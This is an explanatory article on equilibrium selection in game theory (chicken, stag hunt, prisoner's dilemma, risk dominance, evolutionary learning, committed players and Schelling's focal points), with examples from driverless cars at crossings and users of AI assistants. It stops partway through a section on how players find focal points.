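# Which equilibrium people and AI systems settle on, and whether developers can shape it

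## Games with more than one stable outcome, and where people and AI systems play them

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the question of which stable outcome players settle on when a situation has more than one. For example, when a pedestrian and a driverless car reach a street crossing without traffic lights, either could give way. If cars in one town always drive on and pedestrians always wait, neither side gains by changing its habit alone. A pedestrian who steps out risks injury, and a car that stops for someone with no plan to cross loses time. If cars in the next town always stop and pedestrians always cross, that habit is just as stable, since a pedestrian who waited would lose time and a car that drove on would hit someone. The two towns can have identical streets and interests but differ in what each side expects of the other.

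Pedestrians already encounter driverless cars at crossings. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars are in 15 US cities and that the number is rising. Among human drivers, the custom about who yields varies from place to place. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome who cross calmly because they know when a driver will yield, while tourists hesitate and dash through the same traffic.

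### Payoffs, best replies and Nash equilibrium

Game theorists describe a situation like this as a *game*. Each player has some choices, and each combination of choices gives every player a *payoff*, a number for how good the outcome is for them. A *payoff matrix* is a table of these payoffs. A player's *best reply* is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own.

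Here is one possible payoff matrix for the crossing. The car's payoff, which represents the interests of its passengers and operator, comes first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Car drives on | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If the pedestrian waits, the car does best to drive on, getting 3 instead of 2. If the car drives on, the pedestrian does best to wait, getting 1 instead of −10. These choices therefore form a Nash equilibrium. Because the payoffs are symmetric, it is also an equilibrium for the car to yield and the pedestrian to cross. Game theorists call this game *chicken*, after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. It also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Each goes one time in twelve, which leaves the other indifferent between going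 and yielding, and they collide on average once in 144 meetings.

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, analyse a richer version in which a father and daughter can wait or cross, and a car can keep its speed, slow down or stop. They find the same pattern, with one equilibrium where the car keeps its speed and the family waits, another where the car stops and the family crosses, and a third that is mixed. If each player picks the choice with the best worst case, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. The compromise where the car slows down and the family waits is not a Nash equilibrium either, because a car that was sure the family would wait would gain by keeping its speed.

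So the definition narrows the possibilities to a few stable outcomes. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) states that when a game has several Nash equilibria, the theory alone does not predict which will occur.

Thinking harder about what the other person will do may not be enough to coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a four-floor department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz there, and she will go only if she expects him. He must therefore also expect her to expect him, she must expect that in turn, and so on without end. They could coordinate if they had *common knowledge* that they will both go to the second floor, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on at every level. *Mutual knowledge* is weaker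 and requires only that everyone knows the fact. If every student in a class has privately heard that the teacher will be late, the lateness is mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once one student says so aloud. People cannot reason through infinitely many levels, but the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) that in practice they need only the first expectation or two and some reason to believe that the rest would hold.

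### Three more games

In chicken, the players want to do different things, with one going and the other yielding, whereas in the *Battle of the Sexes* they want to do the same thing but disagree about what it should be. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but the row player prefers football and the column player prefers a concert.

| | Football | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
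| Concert | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, both outcomes where the players spend the evening together are equilibria. Two companies whose AI agents must trade in a common data format face a similar situation if each has already built its systems around its own format. In both chicken and the Battle of the Sexes, saying that the players coordinated doesn't fully describe their success, because one player always does better than the other.

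The *stag hunt*, based on an example from Rousseau, has no such conflict. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but they may still end up hunting hare, because hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, while stag yields nothing to a hunter who pursues it alone. The hare equilibrium is *risk-dominant* here, meaning that hunting hare has the higher expected payoff for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. A user who hands an AI assistant a whole project takes a similar risk. The result may be worth more than a string of small, easily checked jobs, but only if the assistant completes the project.

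The *prisoner's dilemma* is the most famous of the four and the odd one out. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied its story of prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, to explain an existing game to an audience of psychologists. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. With the sentences that Brilliant's *Game Theory* uses, written as negative payoffs, the matrix is:

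| | Silent | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Confess | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who confesses goes free instead of serving a year if the other stays silent, and serves two years instead of three if the other confesses. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, so the game, played once, has exactly one Nash equilibrium, even though both would prefer the outcome in which they had both stayed silent. Changing what the prisoners expect of each other would not change the result, because even a prisoner who was certain of the other's silence would confess.

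### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

Repeating the game can bring the selection problem back, but not if both players know which round is the last. Both will confess in that round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to stay silent in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hume's two farmers face the same problem. Neither helps with the other's harvest, because a farmer whose own corn is already in would have no reason to return the favour. This argument, called *backward induction*, depends on strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other's reasoning, and the assumptions become stronger as the number of rounds increases.

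Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one. Consider the rule known as *grim trigger*: stay silent until the other player confesses, then confess for ever. Against a partner who follows it, permanent silence costs one year per round, or 1/(1 − δ) years in expectation. Confessing at once costs nothing this round and two years in every later one, 2δ/(1 − δ) in all. Silence is the better choice whenever δ exceeds one half. But confessing in every round is still a best reply to a partner who does the same. With δ at three quarters, which means four rounds on average, the choice between the two rules looks like this:

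| | Grim trigger | Always confess |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | −4, −4 | −9, −6 |
| Always confess | −6, −9 | −8, −8 |

This is a stag hunt. Mutual silence and mutual confession are now both stable, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

The game has other equilibria besides these two. The *folk theorem* is a family of results that game theorists knew long before anyone published a proof. It establishes that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the future matters enough and each player does better on average than they could guarantee themselves against partners set on punishing them. In this game, that means each player must average less than two years in prison a round. An equilibrium can also favour one player. For example, one player could confess every third round while the other always stays silent. If either breaks this pattern,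 both confess in every later round. The favoured player averages eight months a round and the other twenty, and neither gains by breaking the pattern if δ is above roughly 0.83.

A user who returns to the same assistant every day, with no known last day, is in a repeated game of this sort if the assistant's behaviour depends on what happened before. A model that retains nothing between conversations cannot follow grim trigger or any similar rule across them.

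### Who the players are

When one player is an AI system, it is not obvious where its payoffs come from. The most common pairing is one user and one model. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats the user as a principal who delegates a task and the model as the agent who performs it. If the model "defects", for instance by giving a fluent but wrong answer, Hila interprets this as a disposition of the system rather than an intention. On that interpretation, the user has payoffs and the model has a *policy*, a rule that determines what it does in each situation.

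Many users face the same policy, and they affect one another. In Hila's model, users range from those who scrutinise every output to those who accept outputs by default, and they move along that range depending on their trust, the errors they notice and the effort of checking. Acceptance can suit each user individually, but Hila argues that the combined effect is a prisoner's dilemma in which shared standards of knowledge decay. The model is schematic, so this is still a hypothesis about users, but it shows that the game that matters may be the one users play among themselves.

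From the users' side, a widely deployed policy is a *committed player*, one who makes the same choice whatever others do, at least until the next software update. For example, pedestrians who know that every car in a fleet will stop don't have to guess which equilibrium to expect and can just make their best reply.

An AI system with goals of its own would be a full player, with its own payoffs. It and the people it dealt with would form expectations about each other, so both sides would face the regress that trapped Liz and Robert. A developer could no longer simply choose one side's move.

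### What a developer can change

A developer or a lawmaker who dislikes the current equilibrium can try to change the AI's policy, people's expectations, or the payoffs.

Like training, a product's default settings change the policy. A developer who makes every car yield at the crossing has in effect picked the equilibrium in which pedestrians cross, once pedestrians find out. The drawback, described by Soni and Fox (2026) in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, is that people learn they can step out at any moment, and the vehicle may hardly move. Soni and Fox gave a real vehicle a different policy, under which it kept some chance, at times a very small one, of not slowing down. Over 20 crossings each, 27 pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle in 43%. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second and a person on board could cut its power,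 so these numbers will not carry over to a real street. The three emergency stops are better evidence that people take advantage of a guaranteed stop. In each case, the pedestrian admitted to testing the person at the cut-off and said they would have been less aggressive without it.

A policy that works by itself can also fail when other agents follow a different one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment with two language models, one trained on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

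Expectations can change while policy and payoffs stay the same. In McAdams's example, a state announces "Drive on the right" but threatens no penalty. Anyone who now expects others to keep right will want to do the same. *Expressive Law*, which reports experiments with simulated laws, starts from the hypothesis that law has its largest effects on behaviour in this way, by moving people from one equilibrium to another. Social norms also work largely through expectations. In AI, the nearest equivalent is a published statement of intended behaviour, though it may change policy as well as expectations. Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as the final authority for training its model, which makes the document an instrument of policy. One reason for publishing it, according to *Claude's new constitution*, is that people can then tell intended behaviour from unintended. Readers cannot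 check the conduct it describes as directly as drivers can see which side of the road others use.

Institutions that can punish or reward people can change a game's payoffs. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, Hobbes's government makes promises worth keeping by penalizing people who break them. The Scientific American article reports on work by the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball, who describes a possible future in which cities respond to cars that always yield by fining pedestrians, putting up fences and shifting liability onto people who cross illegally. The cars' policy would not change, but stepping out in front of them would no longer be a pedestrian's best response. Institutions can also change expectations, as a regulator does when it only recommends a standard.

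Of these, only changing expectations shapes a *focal point* in the strict sense, which is an outcome that players converge on because it stands out to all of them. Training a car to yield sets one player's move in advance, and a fine changes the payoffs. The distinction matters in practice because McAdams argues that the right expectations are enough to solve coordination problems, while cooperation problems, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the model case, require different payoffs. His distinction is less clear in repeated games, since a prisoner's dilemma without a known end is partly a coordination problem, but it holds for strangers who meet once. If Hila is right that careless reliance on AI is a prisoner's dilemma among users who mostly never meet, a published norm of checking the output will do little by itself, and an employer who penalises unchecked work will do more.

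## Selection by risk, learning and evolution

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria by how much the players get and by how much they stand to lose if someone acts unexpectedly. When these comparisons disagree, as they can in a stag hunt, the best-known models of learning and evolution favour the safer equilibrium, but fairly small changes to those models can reverse the result.

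### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The conflict is easier to see in a stag hunt with one payoff changed. Two hunters who both go after hare now interfere with each other and get 2 each, while a hunter who goes after hare alone still gets 3.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if every player gets more in it than in any other equilibrium. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant here because each hunter gets 4 in it, compared with 2 in the hare equilibrium.

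*Risk dominance* depends on what a player loses by being the only one to switch. A hunter who switches alone from stag to hare gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who switches alone from hare to stag gets nothing instead of 2, a loss of 2. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium and call the one with the larger product risk-dominant. The product is 2 × 2 = 4 for hare and 1 × 1 = 1 for stag, so hare is risk-dominant. Multiplying matters only when the players have different payoffs, because one player's large loss can then outweigh the other's small one.

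In a symmetric game with two choices, an equivalent test uses the players' beliefs. Suppose a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p. The average payoff is then 4p from stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from hare, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. This value is the *belief threshold*, the probability a player's belief that the other will cooperate must exceed for cooperating to be the best choice. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at 1/2, expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, so hare is risk-dominant by this test too.

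Anyone who can change the payoffs can lower the threshold. If a hunter who goes after the stag alone receives 1 in compensation, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and any larger sum makes stag risk-dominant. A refund for failed projects would also lower the threshold for a user deciding whether to hand an AI assistant a whole project or only small jobs.

Harsanyi and Selten believed that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when it differs from the risk-dominant one. Harsanyi dropped this view in 1995 and made risk dominance the deciding criterion.

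### Small doubts about the payoffs

A little uncertainty about payoffs can be enough to select the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a *global game*, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two choices, players are left with only the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero.

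The stag hunt shows how the proof works. Let v be each hunter's payoff when both hunt hare, and v + 1 the payoff to a lone hare hunter. The table above has v = 2. The belief threshold is then v/3. Whatever the other hunter does, hare is best if v is above 3, and stag is best if v is below 0, perhaps because the hares are diseased. If v is between 0 and 3, the game has both equilibria.

Suppose a hunter's estimate of v is exactly 3. The other hunter's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and if it is higher, the other will certainly hunt hare. The chance that the other hunts stag is therefore at most 1/2, but hunting stag is worthwhile only if that chance is close to 1. So this hunter chooses hare, as does anyone with an estimate slightly below 3. Once both players know that, the same reasoning applies to an estimate of 2.9, then 2.8, and so on down to 1.5, where an even chance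 is just enough to justify hunting stag. The same argument in reverse starts at 0 and works up to 1.5. The only rule left is to hunt hare if the estimate is above 1.5 and stag if it is below. At v = 2, with small errors, both hunt hare.

The stag equilibrium disappears even when both hunters are almost sure that v is 2, because the value is not common knowledge. With errors of up to 0.1, a hunter who sees 2 knows that the other may have seen 2.2 and would then think 2.4 possible, and so on. After six such steps the estimates are above 3, where nobody hunts stag. If someone publicly announced the exact value to both hunters, both equilibria would return, and the theory would again not predict which one the hunters play.

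Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say that a large literature applying the idea began with Morris and Shin's 1998 model of currency attacks, in which each speculator does better to attack if others do. The prediction is less reliable in bigger games. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, covers games with any number of players and choices in which higher choices by some players make higher choices more attractive to the rest. It proves that one outcome still survives as the errors shrink to zero, but which one may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed.

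### Counting mistakes

Players in evolutionary models reason much less. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studies a population that shifts over time towards whichever choice currently does better, but whose members occasionally make mistakes. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) sets out a standard version in which everyone plays against everyone else and chooses the best reply to what the others did last time. The mistakes can be slips, deliberate experiments, or the choices of newcomers who don't know the custom.

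Where such a population ends up depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. Suppose there are 101 hunters, each of whom faces the other 100, and stag is the best reply only when more than two thirds of the others hunt stag. If all of them hunt stag, 34 must switch by mistake before hare becomes the best reply for the rest. If all of them hunt hare, 67 must switch before stag becomes the best reply. When each hunter errs with a small probability ε, the chance of leaving stag is roughly proportional to ε³⁴ and the chance of leaving hare to ε⁶⁷. As mistakes become rarer, the second chance becomes negligible compared with the first, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

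An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if a population occupies it almost all the time in the long run when mistakes are rare. In 1993 Peyton Young reached the same result from a different model, which suits interactions between buyers and sellers. In each period, one person from each group sees an incomplete sample of what happened recently, then plays. Bokrantz illustrates Young's model with a stag hunt that has the payoffs above. Neither model requires common knowledge, so people could arrive at the risk-dominant equilibrium without any of the reasoning in a global game.

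But the long run may be extremely long. If each of the 101 hunters errs in one period out of a hundred on average and otherwise plays a best reply, the chance that 34 err in the same period is less than one in 10⁴¹. A population that starts out hunting stag will in practice keep hunting it. Weidenholzer repeats an example from Mailath and colleagues: many people consider the QWERTY keyboard inefficient, but it has so many users that scattered individual changes will not replace it within any reasonable time.

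Hare takes over much faster when people deal only with their neighbours. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compared this with everyone meeting everyone. Suppose the 101 hunters stand in a circle, each plays only with the person on either side, and not everyone reconsiders at the same moment. All of them hunt stag until one switches to hare by mistake. The hunters next to this one now have one neighbour of each kind, and at even odds hare is better. If they reconsider first, they switch, their own neighbours follow, and hare spreads around the circle. One mistake can therefore move everyone to hare, but going back takes at least 50, since any two adjacent hare hunters keep each other at hare and win back the rest. As a result, the expected wait for hare to take over no longer grows with the size of the population as it did when everyone met everyone.

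Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large populations that mix uniformly, while evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact in small neighbourhoods. In a large, uniformly mixing population, the timing of a developer's launch is important because a habit that forms while a system is new can last even if it is not risk-dominant. In small neighbourhoods, an early habit of trust needs more protection because a few people who abandon it can start its collapse.

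### How the prediction fails or reverses

The counting argument assumes that mistakes are equally likely everywhere. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, doubted this because people who already get the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. In their example, the payoff-dominant equilibrium yields 8 and the risk-dominant one yields 6. Leaving the payoff-dominant equilibrium takes mistakes by about 40% of the population, while leaving the risk-dominant one takes 60%. If people err at rate ε in and around the risk-dominant equilibrium but at rate ε to the power a around the payoff-dominant one, then any a above 3/2 reverses the prediction in a large population. In the stag hunt above, a must exceed roughly 2. If hare hunters err once in a hundred times, stag hunters would have to err less than once in ten thousand. If stag hunters erred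 half as often as hare hunters, or a tenth as often, the long-run prediction would not change.

Bergin and Lipman also proved more generally that a suitable choice of small mistake rates can select any long-run outcome of the mistake-free process. Such predictions are therefore only as reliable as their account of why people make mistakes. The prediction that the risk-dominant choice will be selected is more robust when people interact mainly with their neighbours. According to Weidenholzer's account of work by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, a small cluster can still start the spread of that choice, but the number of mistakes needed to undo it grows with the population, so unequal mistake rates no longer matter in a large enough population.

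Even a choice that nobody would knowingly make can overturn the result. Weidenholzer shows this with a game where the safe choice yields 3 or 2 and the risky one yields 4 or 0. A third choice is always bad for the person who makes it, and it makes a safe partner lose 2W but a risky partner only W. If one of 101 safe players makes this choice by mistake, the risky choice becomes everyone else's best reply whenever W is above 297. Here too, the reversal happens when everyone meets everyone, but not in a large circle of neighbours.

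How people learn also affects which equilibrium they reach. Those who copy whoever did best, instead of working out a best reply, ignore what they might lose. If two stag hunters meet, they get 4, more than any hare hunter, and others imitate them. According to Weidenholzer, Robson and Vega-Redondo found that imitation leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium when people meet at random. Letting people move between places where the same game is played has a similar effect, because they leave the places where everyone plays safe and gather where the payoff is higher. If some cannot move, the two conventions may coexist.

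Appetite for risk can also decide the outcome. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) replaced the average payoff of a choice, E[R], with (1/β) log E[e^(βR)]. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, and a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones. They proved that a high enough β makes the payoff-dominant equilibrium stochastically stable, while a low enough β favours the equilibrium with the better worst case. With the stag hunt payoffs above and equally likely mistakes, the switch happens at a β of about 0.28. This is a modest appetite for risk, since an agent with that β values a coin toss between 4 and 0 at about 2.5 instead of 2.

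The developer of a learning agent can set such a number directly. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tested agents in a stag hunt over many steps, using *self-play*, in which each agent trains against copies of itself. When a parameter was set for little risk aversion, the agents settled on stag and earned about 60 as a team. When it was set for strong risk aversion, they settled on hare and earned about 20. Hare was always worth 2 per round and a successful stag hunt was worth 4, so the belief threshold for one round was exactly 1/2 and neither choice was risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's test. The experiment shows that the parameter can determine the outcome when neither choice is risk-dominant, but it does not test whether the parameter can lead agents to stag when the threshold is 2/3. The agents that hunted stag also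 lost much more when their partner began to behave erratically.

*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) describes a route to the stag equilibrium that does not depend on attitudes to risk. Each hunter prepares equipment, gets an imperfect look at the other's, and then either goes ahead or calls off the hunt and starts again after a delay. The hunt takes place only if both go ahead. Suppose the usual outcome is hare, but the other hunter sometimes brings stag equipment by mistake and goes through with it. A patient hunter can prepare for stag every time and call off the hunt until the other's equipment looks right. If that mistake happens once in a hundred times and the view is almost perfect, waiting for stag is better than hunting hare in the game above when each delay reduces the payoff by less than about 1%.

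Kuhle proved that as players see each other more clearly and lose less from delays, small mistakes lead them to stag with a probability approaching one in every equilibrium, even when hare is risk-dominant. This result requires that each player can call off the hunt. If either can force it to go ahead without a penalty, the hare equilibrium returns. An AI agent that shows its plan and waits for approval gives its user a similar power, though only the user has it.

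Two learners who don't know the payoffs can miss the better equilibrium even when it is not the riskier one. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulated pairs who started with even odds of choosing stag and raised the probability of whatever had paid off. When the stag was worth four times a sure hare, stag was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, because a player who knew the payoffs would have needed only a 1/4 chance that the other would help. The fastest learners still settled on stag in only half the runs. They hunted stag together in about one of their first four rounds, and by then many had already learned to prefer hare. Pairs that learned a tenth as fast settled on stag in about 90% of runs. Mistakes also helped, most at rates of 20% to 30%, because they gave the pair more chances to discover what stag was worth.

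### Committed players in a stag hunt

So far everyone in the population has adjusted to everyone else, but an AI system with a fixed policy does not adjust. Suppose that people meet partners at random, that a share a of these partners are AI agents that always hunt stag, and that people cannot tell the agents from humans. If a share s of the other people hunt stag, a random partner does so with probability a + (1 − a)s. Stag is a best reply only if this probability is at least 2/3, so s must be at least (2/3 − a)/(1 − a).

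| Share of partners who are AI agents committed to stag | Share of other people who must hunt stag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 1/3 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 33% |
| 2/3 | 0% |

The first few machines change little. At one third, a person who thinks others are equally likely to choose stag or hare is indifferent between the two, and it takes about as many human mistakes to leave the hare equilibrium as to leave the stag equilibrium. Above one third, stag becomes the stochastically stable choice. At two thirds, the hare equilibrium disappears, because stag is at least as good as hare for a person even if no other human hunts it.

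These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate for any real system. People who could recognise the machines would hunt stag with them but might go on hunting hare with each other, so the threshold among humans would not move. They might also treat the machines worse, since the experiments that *The art of compensation* reviews found people more selfish towards artificial players. Until enough people switch to stag, a committed machine gets nothing whenever it meets a hare hunter, and the person or company it acts for bears that loss.

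Removing the stag equilibrium takes half as many committed machines as removing the hare equilibrium. If more than a third of partners always hunt hare, the safe choice, the chance of meeting a stag hunter stays below the required 2/3 even when every human hunts stag. A developer who makes an assistant cautious by default could therefore remove the better equilibrium for everyone with a fairly small share of the market. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) also finds, in a general stag hunt, that enough committed cooperators eliminate the bad outcome and enough committed defectors make the good one unreachable.

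Fewer committed players may be enough if people imitate other players. In the calculation above, machines only change the odds of meeting a stag hunter, but imitators can also copy the machines. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) analysed a game in which matching pays the same on either choice, so the threshold is 1/2. When ordinary players could copy committed ones, about 21 committed players for every 100 ordinary ones were enough to switch the whole population to their choice quickly, however strongly payoffs influenced whom people copied. With fewer, the time needed could grow exponentially with population size.

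Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found a similar jump in a simulated stag hunt with 10,000 players. Almost no ordinary players cooperated until committed cooperators made up about 15% of the population, and then all of them did. The tipping point depended on how closely players followed payoffs. In the version of the model for very large populations, the tipping point was about 40 committed players for every 100 ordinary ones when players followed payoffs fairly closely, and about 8 when they followed them loosely. When players followed payoffs very closely, there was no tipping point.

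Where committed agents are placed also matters, as *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) notes of research on committed minorities in networks. In Ellison's circle with two neighbours each, a person hunts stag only if both neighbours do. Machines that always hunt stag would convert nobody outside their group if placed in one block, but would convert everyone if placed in every second position, even if all the humans began with hare. The alternating arrangement requires machines in half of all positions, whereas with random meetings it took two thirds to rule out hare.

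### Committed players in chicken

A machine that always cooperates has a very different effect in chicken, where the best reply to a partner who yields is to go. Suppose drivers from one large population meet at random on a road too narrow for two cars, with the same payoffs as in the street crossing. With no machines, each driver goes one time in twelve, as in the mixed equilibrium at the crossing.

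Suppose a share a of the cars are AI-driven and always yield, and again nobody can recognise them. Human drivers then go more often, until a random car again goes one time in twelve. Each human therefore goes with probability 1/(12(1 − a)), which is one time in six if half the cars are AI-driven. Collisions still happen in one of every 144 meetings, because the increase in how often humans go exactly offsets the AI cars' yielding. This continues until AI cars make up 11/12 of the traffic, after which every human always goes.

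Cardillo and Masuda found the same pattern in their simulations of chicken, which they call the hawk-dove game. Ordinary players cooperated less as the number of committed cooperators rose. The effect reversed when payoffs only weakly influenced whom players copied, and under a different rule of imitation, a critical mass of committed players produced cooperation even in chicken. The warning about exploitation is therefore strongest for people who pay close attention to what they can gain. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* also assumes such people, and its rational agents all defect against a large enough group of committed cooperators.

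The two games differ more sharply when people can recognise the other player's strategy. Someone who recognises a committed stag hunter joins the hunt, and both get 4, whereas a driver who recognises a car that always yields goes every time and gets 3 to the car's 1. The developer can avoid this without making the car aggressive. If people know that the car goes slightly more often than one time in twelve, their best reply is to yield to it. Soni and Fox tested a vehicle based on the same principle, which kept some chance of not slowing down. With these payoffs, a small chance is enough only because a collision is so harmful, and a person who misjudges the car suffers the full harm.

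## Selection by what stands out

People cannot use payoffs or risks to choose between equilibria when these are the same in every equilibrium. For example, two people who win a prize for naming the same side of a coin do equally well with heads or tails. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people coordinate in such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). In the informal trials described in Schelling (1980), 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails.

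### Schelling's puzzles

In the best-known puzzle, two people must meet in New York City on a given day, but they haven't been told where or when and cannot communicate. More than half of Schelling's respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Many other places would have worked just as well. Schelling thought respondents might have chosen Grand Central because they were in New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York run to that station. What stands out depends on who the players are and what they know about each other. Ordinary people lost in a circular area may head for its centre, but only someone who knows mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

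People also tend to choose an option that is the only one of its kind. In one trial, people imagined that they had parachuted into an area with one house and many crossroads and had to find their partner. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads all chose different ones. When the map had many houses and a single crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. If a map has three similar houses, two people who both head for a house have only one chance in three of meeting, even if a house is more striking than a crossroads.

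A focal point can even settle a conflict of interest. In another version of the coin problem, a Battle of the Sexes played for money, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2 if both choose heads, and the amounts are reversed if both choose tails. Sixteen of the 22 A players chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B players, although B earns more if both choose tails.

Whoever describes a problem to the players has some influence over how they solve it, because the wording can move the focal point. When two people had to divide $100 without talking, 36 of 40 claimed half. In a problem with the same abstract structure, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax. Their incomes had no effect on what any pair of proposals would cost them, but 12 of 16 proposed $10 and $15, in proportion to income.

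### Why payoffs alone cannot explain this

Standard game theory assumes that the names of the options don't affect what players choose. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) considers a game where two players win if they match. It proves that if choices depend neither on the names of the options nor on which player is which, each player must choose every option with equal probability. With n options, they match one time in n.

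Two of Schelling's respondents drawn at random would have matched on heads or tails 75% of the time, compared with 50% by blind choice. When respondents tried to tick the same square in a four-by-four grid, 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner, so a random pair would have matched at least a third of the time, compared with one time in sixteen by blind choice.

Swapping the names on one player's coin leaves the payoffs unchanged, but the players now win by naming different sides. A theory that ignores names must predict equal success in both games. In practice, naming different sides is harder than naming the same side, because two people who cannot talk have no obvious way to decide which of them should say heads.

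### Precedent and common knowledge

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis extended Schelling's idea from single meetings to lasting habits. He recalls that local telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off without warning after three minutes. If both people called back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller calls back. A rule that the older person calls back would have worked nearly as well. The custom lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended.

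Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. Precedent keeps a convention going, because an equilibrium that people have reached before stands out.

But a precedent can have more than one interpretation. Suppose Ann phoned Ben yesterday and called back when the line dropped. Today Ben phones Ann, and the line drops again. The precedent could mean that Ann should call back, or that the original caller should, who today is Ben. Lewis points out that any past case resembles the present one in countless ways, and that precedents work only because people have learned to notice mostly the same resemblances. More cases help. If Ben had called back on a few days when he had placed the call, that would rule out "Ann always calls back". A machine trained on the same cases might still learn a different rule from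 the one people learned, and if both rules fit every case, nobody would find out until a situation arose where they called for different actions.

Precedents produce expectations gradually, while a public announcement can produce them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a story about messy diners to show what an announcement adds. Suppose two diners both have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped. Neither diner wipes at the first ring. Each then reasons that if their own face had been clean, the other would have seen no sauce, inferred that the messy face was the one they couldn't see, and wiped at the first ring. Both therefore wipe at the second ring. Both already knew that at least one face was messy, but the announcement made it common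 knowledge.

Lewis sets out conditions under which a public event gives people *reason* to believe something, reason to believe that others have reason to believe it, and so on, whether or not they think it through. For example, when a broadcast tells drivers to keep right, everyone must have reason to believe that the broadcast happened, that everyone else has reason to believe it happened, and that drivers will keep right as a result. They must also share standards of reasoning and background knowledge, and know that they do.

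That last condition is doubtful when one of the players is a machine. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, argue that mainstream game theory took its ideas of common knowledge and convention from later authors and so overlooked some of the most valuable parts of Lewis's work. One is the idea that an event *indicates* a conclusion to a particular person. A driver's flashing headlights may indicate "go ahead" to a pedestrian but nothing to a driverless car, even if both detect the flash.

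### How players find a focal point

Theorists disagree about the reasoning that leads people to a focal point. In one question from an experiment in Nottingham, people had to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario.

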